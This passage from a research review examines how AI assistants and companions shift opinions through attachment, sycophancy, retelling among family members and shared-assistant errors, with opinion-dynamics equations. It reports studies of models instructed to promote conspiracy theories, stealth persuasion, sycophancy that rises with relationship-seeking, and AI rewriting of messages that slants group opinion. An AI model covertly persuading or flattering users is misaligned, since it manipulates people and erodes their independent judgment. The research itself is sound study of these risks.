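Other evidence on warmth is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews one study in which a warm style did not make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which users trusted an extroverted financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (*COMPANIONSIM*, 2026) showed people transcripts of simulated conversations in which a chatbot validated the user, expressed emotions or claimed a personal bond. Both a group of 628 Americans and a second group of 3,646 people in four countries liked and trusted these chatbots less than neutral ones. However, the participants were reading someone else's conversation, and affectionate language can seem foolish to people it isn't addressed to.

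Kirk and colleagues also collected data on influence, which offer a much better test. In the policy conversations, the model argued for one side, and participants rated their support for the policy before and after. Once a week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to keep taking part in the study. The researchers left the results for a separate paper.

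Because each person was randomly assigned a more or less relationship-seeking model, these data can be used to test whether the relationship itself adds persuasion. If it does, the friendlier models should change opinions more than the colder ones, and the gap should widen over the four weeks as attachment grows. The effect should also be largest near the moderate setting, where attachment was strongest. If the friendlier models are more persuasive on the first day but their lead never grows, their pleasant style is more likely to be the explanation.

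### What social media creators can teach

Followers of social media creators also form bonds with people they have never met. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a large field experiment on the political consequences. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 US election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. One group got creators who mostly covered politics. Another got creators who made videos about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally raised a policy issue. A third got creators who avoided politics almost entirely. The main results come from participants who could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political videos, because the payment got them to watch.

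Political and mostly apolitical creators both moved their followers' political positions to the left by roughly 0.1 SD, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants watched about 60 videos, of which about 12 (20%) were political for those following mostly apolitical creators and about 46 (77%) for those following political ones. Chmel and colleagues calculate that, on attitudes to the parties, the mostly apolitical creators were about three times as persuasive per political video, though they did not persuade more in total.

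Chmel and colleagues suggest that creators who seldom discuss politics earn trust, which makes their rare political remarks more persuasive. Participants rated these creators as more trustworthy than the political creators but felt no more connected to them. Influence was larger among participants who felt most connected to their creators, though they may have felt connected because they had come to agree with them. The average effect per political video can also mislead, because if the first dozen videos do most of the persuading, a creator who makes only a dozen will seem more persuasive per video. On overall political positions, the mostly apolitical creators did not reliably have more influence than fortnightly texts and emails about the same issues that weren't tied to any personality.

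Like these creators, an AI companion spends most of its time on everyday matters and may have earned some trust by the time politics comes up. But a companion's user usually chooses the subject, while viewers expect a creator to choose it. The nearest AI equivalent is the stealth assistant tested by Velez and colleagues, which had only slight influence, in keeping with how rarely it argued its side on basic income. Only 44% of the people assigned to it ever had a conversation in which it did so. The average across everyone assigned was 1.2 such conversations, about a tenth of the number of political videos that followers of the mostly apolitical creators saw.

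The analogy also fails because creators gain credibility by taking a risk that an AI companion does not. A cookery creator who speaks up about health insurance has a life outside the videos and could lose followers, so viewers can take the remark as sincere. Creators also speak in public, where critics and other followers can answer them, while nobody else hears what a companion tells its user. This privacy could make a companion's claims easier to accept, but the creator experiment cannot show whether it does.

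### How attachment could still matter

Attachment could increase influence by making each conversation more persuasive or by producing more conversations in which the user wants advice, and the evidence is better for the second.

People who ask a companion about more of their decisions give it more chances to affect them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models raised reliance by under 3 points. The reliance measure combined wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and having used its information or advice. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, and this gap grew during the month. Bringing personal problems to an AI therefore seems to matter more than how affectionate the AI is. Most people in the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues reported following advice from a chatbot they had only just started using,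 so people who use a chatbot daily could act on its advice often without being especially attached to it.

Disclosure might make each conversation more persuasive, since a companion that knows what its user fears could choose its arguments accordingly. But relationship-seeking added only 2.5 points to participants' comfort with sharing personal thoughts, which was already high, averaging 68 out of 100 across all versions of the model. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model's knowledge of a person also added little to its persuasiveness. Since both effects are small, their combined effect should be smaller still, although a companion that learns a secret nobody else knows might use it in ways these studies did not test.

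An attached user may also be less suspicious. Warnings like the one Orchinik and Rand tested make people harder to persuade, so a user who stops expecting persuasion could lose that protection. Seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, one of the largest changes in the four-week trial, might lower suspicion. No experiment has yet tested whether warnings work less well on people who are attached to the AI they are warned about.

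Fear of losing the relationship is the least tested way that attachment might add influence. People sometimes go along with a friend's or relative's view because they could lose that person's goodwill by disagreeing. An AI companion rarely becomes less friendly, so a user can contradict it safely. The company behind it can still change or close the service, and Kirk and colleagues cite reports of users in distress when this happened. That gives the company leverage over whether people keep subscribing, but it is harder to see how it would change their opinion of, for example, a tax.

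A companion could also gain influence if the people who would have given different advice drop out of the user's life. *Tailored to you* cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which AI use over time lowered satisfaction with human interaction. Kirk and colleagues found no change in social connection after a month of short daily conversations. That is some reassurance about moderate use, but less about people who spend hours a day with a companion and had few confidants to begin with.

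### Why companions may change few opinions

Companions tend to agree with their users, and the qualities that create attachment seem to strengthen this tendency. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model for sycophancy, its score rose from 37% at the most relationship-avoiding setting to 89% at the most relationship-seeking one, though these settings went slightly beyond the range that participants used. A companion that takes the user's side is unlikely to change their mind, but it can make them surer of what they already think, which is closer to what Lazarsfeld's team called reinforcement.

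A company could train a companion to be affectionate and also to argue for something, but the two aims conflict. Users who came for comfort may resent a lecture, and many would probably leave. The company would have more success steering them on matters where they have no firm view and have asked for help.

People rarely discuss politics even with general-purpose assistants, and those who open a companion app for comfort or romance probably do so even less often, though there seem to be no published counts for companion apps. Users do ask companions whether to leave a partner, change jobs or stop speaking to a parent. Few people have fixed opinions on these questions or hear rival campaigns about them.

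## How users pass AI-shaped views to friends and family

A man asks an AI assistant whether his town should keep adding fluoride to its water and concludes that the objections are weak. He tells his sister this at lunch, and she may never learn that the view came from an AI. The assistant can change her mind through him only if he accepts its view, thinks it worth repeating and puts it into his own words, and if she takes it seriously as his opinion.

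The assistant takes the place of the newspaper in a two-step flow of influence, first to the user and then to people the user knows. No published experiment seems to have followed an AI's persuasion as far as the user's friends or relatives. But researchers have tested parts of the chain separately, and older experiments on voting give a rough idea of how much people who are close influence each other.

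### Votes that spread through households and close friends

People who live together tend to vote alike, but a common cause could explain this, as with the doctors who adopted tetracycline. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, tested for influence directly with two canvassing experiments in households with two registered voters. Whoever answered the door heard, at random, either an appeal to vote or a talk about recycling. Nickerson then checked whether the other person in the household voted. The recycling talk served as a placebo, so the only systematic difference between the two groups of households was what the canvasser had said. In both experiments, about 60% of the effect passed on:

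share passed on = effect on the other voter ÷ effect on the person who answered the door

When a canvasser talks to one person at the door, others in the household may overhear and so receive the message directly. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2017), in *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families*, reduced this risk by sending text messages to young Danes before two elections. They estimated that about 30% of the effect spilled over to other people in the household, including parents, but the direct effects were so small that they could not be certain any spillover had occurred. They also cite a study of mailed appeals by Sinclair and colleagues, in which the spillover was slightly more than half the size of Nickerson's. The usual figure may therefore be nearer a third than 60%.

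*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment conducted with Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million adult users saw a reminder to vote with photos of friends who said they had voted, about 611,000 saw the reminder without photos, and 613,000 saw no reminder. Public records for 6.3 million users showed that the reminder with photos raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the one without photos had no measurable effect.

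Turnout also rose among close friends of the people who saw the photos. Bond and colleagues identified close friends by how often two people interacted on the site. Each close friend who received the message made a user about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. The other 93% of friendships had no detectable effect on voting. The average user had about ten close friends, so these small effects added up to an estimated 280,000 votes, compared with 60,000 from the message itself. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2012 repeat of the experiment, which produced an estimated 90,000 votes directly and another 180,000 through close friends.

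The message influenced each close friend less than it influenced the person who saw it. The effect on one friend was about 57% as large in 2010 and 42% as large in 2012, in the same range as the household experiments. The totals are larger only because each person has several close friends. All these estimates are imprecise. Some of the influence may also have passed through Facebook's own display, since people who clicked "I Voted" could appear in their friends' reminders.

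### Why turnout may be a poor guide to opinion

Suppose an assistant increases its user's support for a policy by 1 percentage point, which is about what Velez and colleagues estimated, with much uncertainty, for eight weeks of stealth persuasion. If opinions passed on at Nickerson's rate of 60%, the other person in the household would move by 0.6 points, and at the Danish rate of 30%, by 0.3 points. Someone who heard the view only from that second person would move by 0.36 points at Nickerson's rate or 0.09 at the Danish rate.

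Opinions may not spread at the same rate as voting. Most people already agree that they ought to vote, so a reminder only has to prompt them to act. But a woman who hears her husband's new view on rent control can disagree with it.

People also often vote together. In a survey of more than 4,000 Danish voters, Bhatti and colleagues found that about 60% had gone to the polling station with another voter, and 81% of those had gone with a family member they lived with. Someone can get a partner to vote by picking up the car keys, without making any argument, whereas an opinion reaches other people only when somebody expresses it. Voting together may be why the Danish text messages had no detectable effect on parents whose children had moved out.

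*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. If attitudes and actions respond to different things within one person, there is little reason to expect them to spread between people at the same rate. Opinions could even spread further than votes, since a couple can keep discussing a subject for years after an election.

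For an opinion, the share that passes on depends on several things at once:

effect on the listener = effect on the user × chance that the user brings it up × share of the view that survives retelling × weight the listener gives it

If each of the last three terms were 0.5, the listener would move one-eighth as far as the user. To match Nickerson's 60%, each would have to be about 0.84, which seems high for most of what people learn from an assistant. Nobody has measured these terms for opinions that began with an AI, but there is some evidence on each.

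### What people choose to repeat

People repeat only some of what they come to believe. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which AI-shaped beliefs they might pass on. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false.

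The table shows how far belief moved, in points. The first three rows come from separate experiments, and the last three from the fourth.

| Model | When it promoted the theory | When it debunked the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
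| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking it, and its standard safeguards made little difference. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and said they learned more new information. But debunking caused more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion.

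Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. Promotion weakened partly because the model didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of the promoting conversations. In setting out the facts, it often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before but still had some effect, because it could mislead people with a selective choice of true facts.

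A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points even among people it had been told to convince, which shows that a developer can build this kind of resistance into a model.

Participants in the last experiment also wrote a post about their theory for an imaginary social media page, both before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After promotion, the share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and by 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed the posts about three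 times as much as promotion did.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people protect their reputations by being careful about repeating claims that might be false. On average, debunking made people less willing to spread a theory even when their own belief in it had not fallen. Counting how many users change their minds could therefore be a misleading measure of what users go on to tell others.

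If people are less guarded on messaging apps, as Valeriani and Vaccari's survey suggests, they may find it easier to mention a half-believed conspiracy theory to a brother than to post it publicly. But the brother will also remember who told him, which could make them more careful. The experiment covered only public posts, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

If the same pattern holds in private, users will pass on an assistant's corrections more readily than its falsehoods. But the falsehoods they do pass on may be harder to correct. In the experiments, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. A relative who heard the claim secondhand would not hear the correction unless the user passed it on too.

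### How the AI source drops out

A user who repeats an assistant's view may leave out its source on purpose or because they have forgotten it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember whether an idea came from themselves or a chatbot. They asked 184 participants for short ideas on problems such as ocean plastic waste, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants did each part either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where the ideas and sentences had come from.

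People were worst at remembering the source when they had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. If the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, the participant's odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95% lower than if they had done both alone. For someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 31%. When the AI had helped with both parts, people remembered the source better than in the mixed cases. They also overestimated how well they had done.

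Putting an AI's idea into one's own words is much like retelling it, so users who restate an assistant's view most freely may be the most likely to forget where it came from. However, the experiment used quick brainstorming tasks, and a conversation that changes someone's mind about a vaccine is probably more memorable. People can also make the opposite mistake and credit an AI with their own idea.

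Research shows that people pick up an assistant's vocabulary and use it in speech, where they cannot paste it from a screen. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted talk. It compared words that ChatGPT favours with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above the control 13 to 18 months after the release, then later fell to 15% below it as the public learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common.

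Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024), Geng, Chen and colleagues had earlier found that AI-style words such as "significant" were becoming more common in talks at machine-learning conferences, although speakers often script such talks.

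The podcast data cannot show whether a speaker got a word from ChatGPT or from another person who had been using it. In either case, listeners heard the word without being told that it came from an AI. Vocabulary is a weak substitute for opinion, however, because using a word does not commit a speaker to a view, and a person can use words typical of ChatGPT to argue against its advice. The decline of "delve" suggests that people may avoid signs of AI use once others can recognise them. If so, they have a reason not to mention the AI when they repeat its answers.

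Forwarding an assistant's answer, unlike retelling it, keeps the wording the same. A screenshot usually shows that the answer came from an assistant, while pasted text doesn't unless the sender mentions it. None of these experiments covers either case.

### What reaches the listener

A listener who doesn't know that a view came from an AI has one less reason to doubt it. If a brother repeats an assistant's argument to his sister, she gets no warning like the one Orchinik and Rand tested, and she hears the argument from someone she trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective. But she also hears much less of the case, because her brother will probably remember only a few of the AI's many claims.

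Chains of AI agents offer a loose analogy for how an opinion changes as people retell it. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had three models judge in turn whether a Taiwanese official should lose office in a recall vote. All three read the same official evidence, but only the first also saw ten slanted comments from social media. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first model's verdict by 0.17 and the third model's by 0.08, a loss of 54%.

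Most of the lasting influence came from the reasons a model passed on. When a model passed on only its verdict and its confidence, later models stayed within 0.02 of the view they formed from the official evidence alone. When it also passed on its reasons, they ended up about 0.10 away. Later models also corrected an inherited verdict more when it was further from their own reading of the evidence. If people behave similarly, someone who explains their view will influence their family more, and a relative who already knows the subject will be harder to persuade. But the models had no relationships to protect and no reputation with one another, so these figures can't be used to estimate the rate at which views spread in a family.

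An assistant may also affect how its user behaves in the next conversation. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students to discuss whether economic growth can help environmental protection. The students first talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed with them, or gave both sides. They then discussed the question by text with a research assistant who they thought was another participant.

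After talking to the disagreeing chatbot, 59% of participants changed their stated position, compared with 31% after the balanced one and 33% after the agreeing one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically reliable. Participants then had a discussion with a human partner. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the disagreeing one. The first group also tended to describe their partner as friendly, while the second more often mentioned the partner's reasoning, even though the partner followed the same script.

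A flattering assistant could therefore make its user more confident in a view but also more willing to back down when a relative objects, which would limit how far the view spreads. The evidence for this is thin. The statistical test treated 502 exchanges as independent, although they came from only 83 people, so the difference in agreement is less certain than it appears. The chatbots also ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

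Most importantly, Song and colleagues could not measure whether a participant changed anyone else's mind, because the research assistant was playing a part. Researchers could measure this with Nickerson's design by randomly assigning one member of a household to a persuasive or a neutral conversation with an AI, and then asking the other member what they thought.

### When an AI joins the conversation

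In a group chat, an assistant can influence people as another participant, including through its reactions to what others say, without anyone having to retell its answers. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. One AI tried to persuade each participant to eat more regularly or more healthily. For three-quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and was sceptical at first. Yuu either became persuaded in the third of five turns or stayed sceptical to the end. Some participants had a short, friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

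Among participants who had this chat, attitudes moved 0.63 points further on a five-point scale when Yuu eventually agreed than when it kept disagreeing. Their acceptance also rose sharply at the turn when Yuu agreed. This looks like conformity, even though Yuu was a machine.

Adding a persuaded Yuu to the conversation did not reliably increase attitude change beyond what the persuading AI achieved alone. Without the friendly chat, the average change with a persuaded Yuu was about 0.16 points smaller than with no Yuu, though that could be chance. A Yuu that remained unpersuaded clearly reduced attitude change, by 0.36 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a doubtful AI can reduce attitude change than that an agreeable one can increase it. In a family chat, an assistant that declined to support an uncle's claim might make it easier for others to stay unconvinced.

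However, each conversation included only one person, and few people object to eating better. Members of a real group also watch each other. If the aunt everyone asks about health accepts the assistant's answer, her agreement may persuade the rest of the family more than the answer does.

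## What happens when members of a group consult the same assistant

Four relatives who each ask the same AI assistant about fluoride in the water will probably hear similar arguments, which they may then hear again from one another. Their final opinions depend on how much weight they give to the assistant, to each other and to their initial views. Mathematical models of opinion make assumptions about these weights explicit and help show which assumptions matter, although several of the numbers in the models are still guesses.

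### Averaging, with and without a starting view

The simplest of these models, published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, represents each opinion as a number. In each round of discussion, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and the others they hear. Under mild conditions, the group ends up agreeing.

Real families can argue for years without agreeing. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model to allow for this. As the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains, each person in their version has an inner view that never changes and expresses a compromise between that view and what others express, so some disagreement remains.

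An assistant can enter either model as an extra voice with a fixed position, *s*:

next view = g × starting view + (1 − g) × [(1 − a) × group average + a × s]

Here g is a person's attachment to their starting view and a is the weight they give the assistant, both between 0 and 1. When g is zero, this is a DeGroot model.

To find where the group settles, suppose its average has stopped moving. If M₀ is the average at the start and M the average at the end, then M = g·M₀ + (1 − g)·[(1 − a)·M + a·s]. Rearranging gives the share of the distance to the assistant's position that the group covers:

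(M − M₀) ÷ (s − M₀) = (1 − g)·a ÷ [g + (1 − g)·a]

If g is zero, meaning the group has no attachment to its starting views, this share is 1 for any a above zero. The group always ends at the assistant's position, because the assistant's view is the only one that doesn't move. A small a only makes this slower. At a = 0.05, the group has moved halfway to the assistant's position after 14 rounds. If only one person in four consults the assistant, moving halfway takes about 55 rounds, but the group still ends at the assistant's position.

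### A family of four

Suppose a family rates its support for fluoridation from 0 to 100. The daughter starts at 20, the father at 40, the mother at 60 and the son at 80, and the assistant argues for 80. With g = 0.2 and a = 0.05, the formula gives 0.04 ÷ 0.24, or one-sixth, so the family's average moves one-sixth of the way to the assistant's position, from 50 to 55. If only the daughter uses the assistant, the family's average weight on it falls to 0.0125, and the average moves just under 5% of the way.

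The table shows where each person settles. In the last column, the assistant tells each user that their starting view is right.

| | Start | No assistant | All four use it | Only the daughter uses it | It agrees with each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 20 | 44 | 49 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Father | 40 | 48 | 53 | 49.1 | 47.6 |
| Mother | 60 | 52 | 57 | 53.1 | 52.4 |
| Son | 80 | 56 | 61 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
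| Average | 50 | 50 | 55 | 51.4 | 50 |

When only the daughter asks, she ends 2.3 points higher than she would have without the assistant, and each of the others ends 1.1 points higher. The three people who never consulted it account for more than half of the family's total movement. This example assumes that everyone's view carries equal weight. If the daughter is the relative everyone asks about health, so that her view makes up half of the family average and the others share the rest equally, each of the others moves 2.9 points instead of 1.1.

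Attachment to a starting view limits the assistant's influence only while that view stays the same. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model in which people begin each discussion with the views they held at the end of the last one. If the family discussed fluoride every Christmas in this model, each discussion would move their average view a sixth of the remaining distance to the assistant's position. After four discussions, the average would be 65.5, more than halfway there.

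### When the assistant agrees with everyone

If the assistant endorses each user's starting view, the family's average stays at 50 because the opposing influences cancel out. The gap between daughter and son shrinks from 60 points to 14.4 rather than 12. If the assistant instead agrees with each person's current view, the gap shrinks to 12.5. In this model, a flattering assistant slows a family's convergence a little but does not drive its members apart.

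Real assistants that flatter their users seem to bring people's decisions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version reduced this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot did.

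Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. Participants' choices probably converged because even a flattering answer contains information the user lacked. They converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. An assistant that agrees with everyone is therefore an extreme case, and a real one probably combines some flattery with a position of its own. However, the participants decided alone, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people argue with each other after consulting a flattering assistant.

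### Two confirmations from one source

The equations describe how far views move, but not whether the group ends up closer to the truth. Suppose a woman believes a claim once two friends have confirmed it, and each friend confirms 10% of false claims. If the friends judge independently, both will confirm only 1% of false claims (0.1 × 0.1). If both repeat the answer of one assistant with the same error rate, she will believe 10% of false claims.

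Neither friend has become less reliable, but because both repeat the same assistant's answers, they never disagree. If they were independent, they would disagree about a false claim 18% of the time, which might prompt the woman to look further.

When members of a group consult the same assistant, it undermines a safeguard in complex contagion, the need to hear an idea from several people before adopting it. If those people all asked the same assistant, only one source has tested the idea, even though several people seem to have done so. In threshold models like the one Watts and Dodds used, a shared assistant could also bring several people to their thresholds at once, without any of them persuading the others.

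Using different assistants helps less than one might hope. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. For yes-or-no answers with error rate q and error correlation r, the chance that two advisers are both wrong is:

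q² + r × q × (1 − q)

With q = 0.1, a correlation of 0.77 would give 7.9%, much closer to the result for one shared assistant than to the 1% for independent friends. The human correlations would give between 1.9% and 3.7%, so friends are not fully independent either. Spiro's figure may exaggerate how alike the models are, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models are also old, but newer ones may not differ more from one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

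Asking one model several times adds even less. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three copies of a model discussed an estimate and were no more accurate than the average of that model's separate estimates.

Advisers who hardly ever disagree on hard questions may share a source. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, start from an eighteenth-century result that the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if its members judge independently and are each right more often than not. They point out that the members of such a group would also visibly disagree. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two would dissent from the rest in about 61% of cases. On any single question, however, unanimity alone doesn't show whether the answer is right.

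People often fail to take into account that sources which agree may share the same origin. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion from one primary source as in one from several independent sources. This was true even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* found the same insensitivity in most of its 78 participants, though some gave independent agreement more weight.

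*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* reports that independent sources became more persuasive than a repeated one as people saw more claims, but that the two had similar weight when there were only a few claims. A person rarely hears from more than two or three relatives on a subject, and people seem to discount repetition least when they hear so few claims. If none of the relatives mentions the assistant, the person also can't know to discount the repetition.

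Two AIs are more likely to share a mistake than an AI and a person are, but people may not account for this when they get a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that a second opinion changed how much people relied on an AI's recommendation, depending on whether the two agreed. Whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI made no significant difference.

### Published models of AI in opinion networks

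*Opinion Dynamics in Two-Step Process* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) expresses the two-step flow as equations. Opinion leaders combine media messages with their own initial views, and everyone else combines the leaders' views with one another's and their own. An assistant could take the place of the media in these equations, but only if just one member of a family uses it, because Wang and colleagues assume that ordinary people never see the original messages. That assumption is false when every member has the assistant on their phone.

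*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published model to the family example. The AI in this model rewrites the messages people send each other, pulling each one slightly toward a fixed position, but gives no advice. If everyone uses it, the equation has the same form as the family's, with the strength of the rewriting in place of a. An AI that only edits messages can therefore affect a group like an extra member whose opinion never changes, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call an "invisible neighbor".

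A small slant can grow because people respond to slanted messages and the AI then slants their replies as well. In the family, one round of editing at a strength of 0.05 would move the average message by 1.5 points (0.05 × 30), but the family's average view settles 5 points from where it started, more than three times as far.

To measure this slant, Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the original meaning. They used automatic classifiers to score each text before and after. The models tended to push posts in the same direction, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The researchers then put the slant of one model, Gemma 3, into a simulation of about 80,000 connected Twitter users. When 60% of the simulated users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, average opinion moved by up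 to 8.9 times the initial slant.

The simulation used assumed values for how stubborn people are and how many use the AI. It also assumed that these users let the AI edit everything they write on the topic, which few people would do in a family chat. WhatsApp's writing suggestions can also change a message before it reaches the reader, but their effect should be much smaller if people use them only for an occasional awkward message.

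The assistant's position can depend on a line in its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically detectable. By editing such a line, a company changes *s* for every group that uses the feature.

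In other models the assistant's position is not fixed. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to the DeGroot model that learns from the people it advises:

AI's next output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's views

Acemoglu and colleagues study whether a group's final view equally reflects each member's independent evidence about some fact. If the AI updates quickly (a low ρ), it feeds back views that it has already shaped, along with the group's existing imbalances. They prove that below a certain ρ, essentially no way of weighting people's views improves learning across all the societies they consider. With slower updating, some weightings do. If a majority is twice as large as the minority and both rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes learning worse.

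In this model, learning improves on every topic when each topic has a separate AI that learns from the people who know it best. These AIs resemble the specialised opinion leaders of Decatur. The result assumes that people rely most on the AI for the topic they know about, and the paper is purely theoretical. A family assistant that remembered everyone's messages could create a similar loop on a small scale by repeating the views of whoever writes most.

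An early simulation shows how much the results depend on the rules. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) simulates people who listen only to views fairly close to their own, and a language model with a fixed opinion. When everyone relied on the model partly, opinions were 38.6% more spread out than when nobody used it. When everyone relied on it completely, the differences disappeared. Partial reliance probably increases the spread because the model pulls people who are already near its position closer and leaves the rest where they are. In the family equation, by contrast, everyone moves toward the assistant however far away they start. Li and colleagues chose all the parameters themselves, so the 38.6% describes their simulation and is not a forecast.

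### Which numbers are measured

Attachment to one's starting view, g, matters most in the family example, and researchers have tested it indirectly. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments and field data that support the Friedkin–Johnsen model in general. The household voting experiments also provide a rough check. If two people in a household give each other's views equal weight, the model predicts that the share of an effect passed from one to the other is (1 − g) ÷ (1 + g), whatever the value of a. A pass-on rate of 60% would imply a g of 0.25, and a rate of 30% a g of 0.54.

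At those two values, a family that gave the assistant a weight of 0.05 would move 13% or 4% of the way to the assistant's position. Uncertainty about g alone changes the result threefold, and opinions may not spread the way voting does. Simulations of AI agents show the same sensitivity. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), small distortions in how the agents expressed their views grew into a confident but wrong consensus when the agents averaged one another's views, but had little effect when the agents held on to their starting views.

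The weight on the assistant, a, is mostly a guess. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data on people answering questions with AI help. Their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight a perfectly rational person would. So people can underuse good advice, though a quarter of the ideal weight could still be far more than 0.05. Bennouna also shows that this caution can help by accident, because it partly offsets the error of counting the same evidence twice.

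Persuasion experiments measure something closer to a single round. The first round moves the family's average by 1.2 points, while one openly persuasive conversation moved people by more than 9 points in the large UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Such conversations are rare outside experiments, so a low average weight is plausible for politics. The weight could be much higher for health, where people often ask assistants questions and report following the answers.

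The editing experiments show that the assistant's position can be measured for a given model and task, but that position may change. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the AI recommended far smaller gifts in conversation than in reply to a direct question. An assistant that moves this far toward its users has much less effect on the group than one that always argues for the same position.

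### Experiments with real groups

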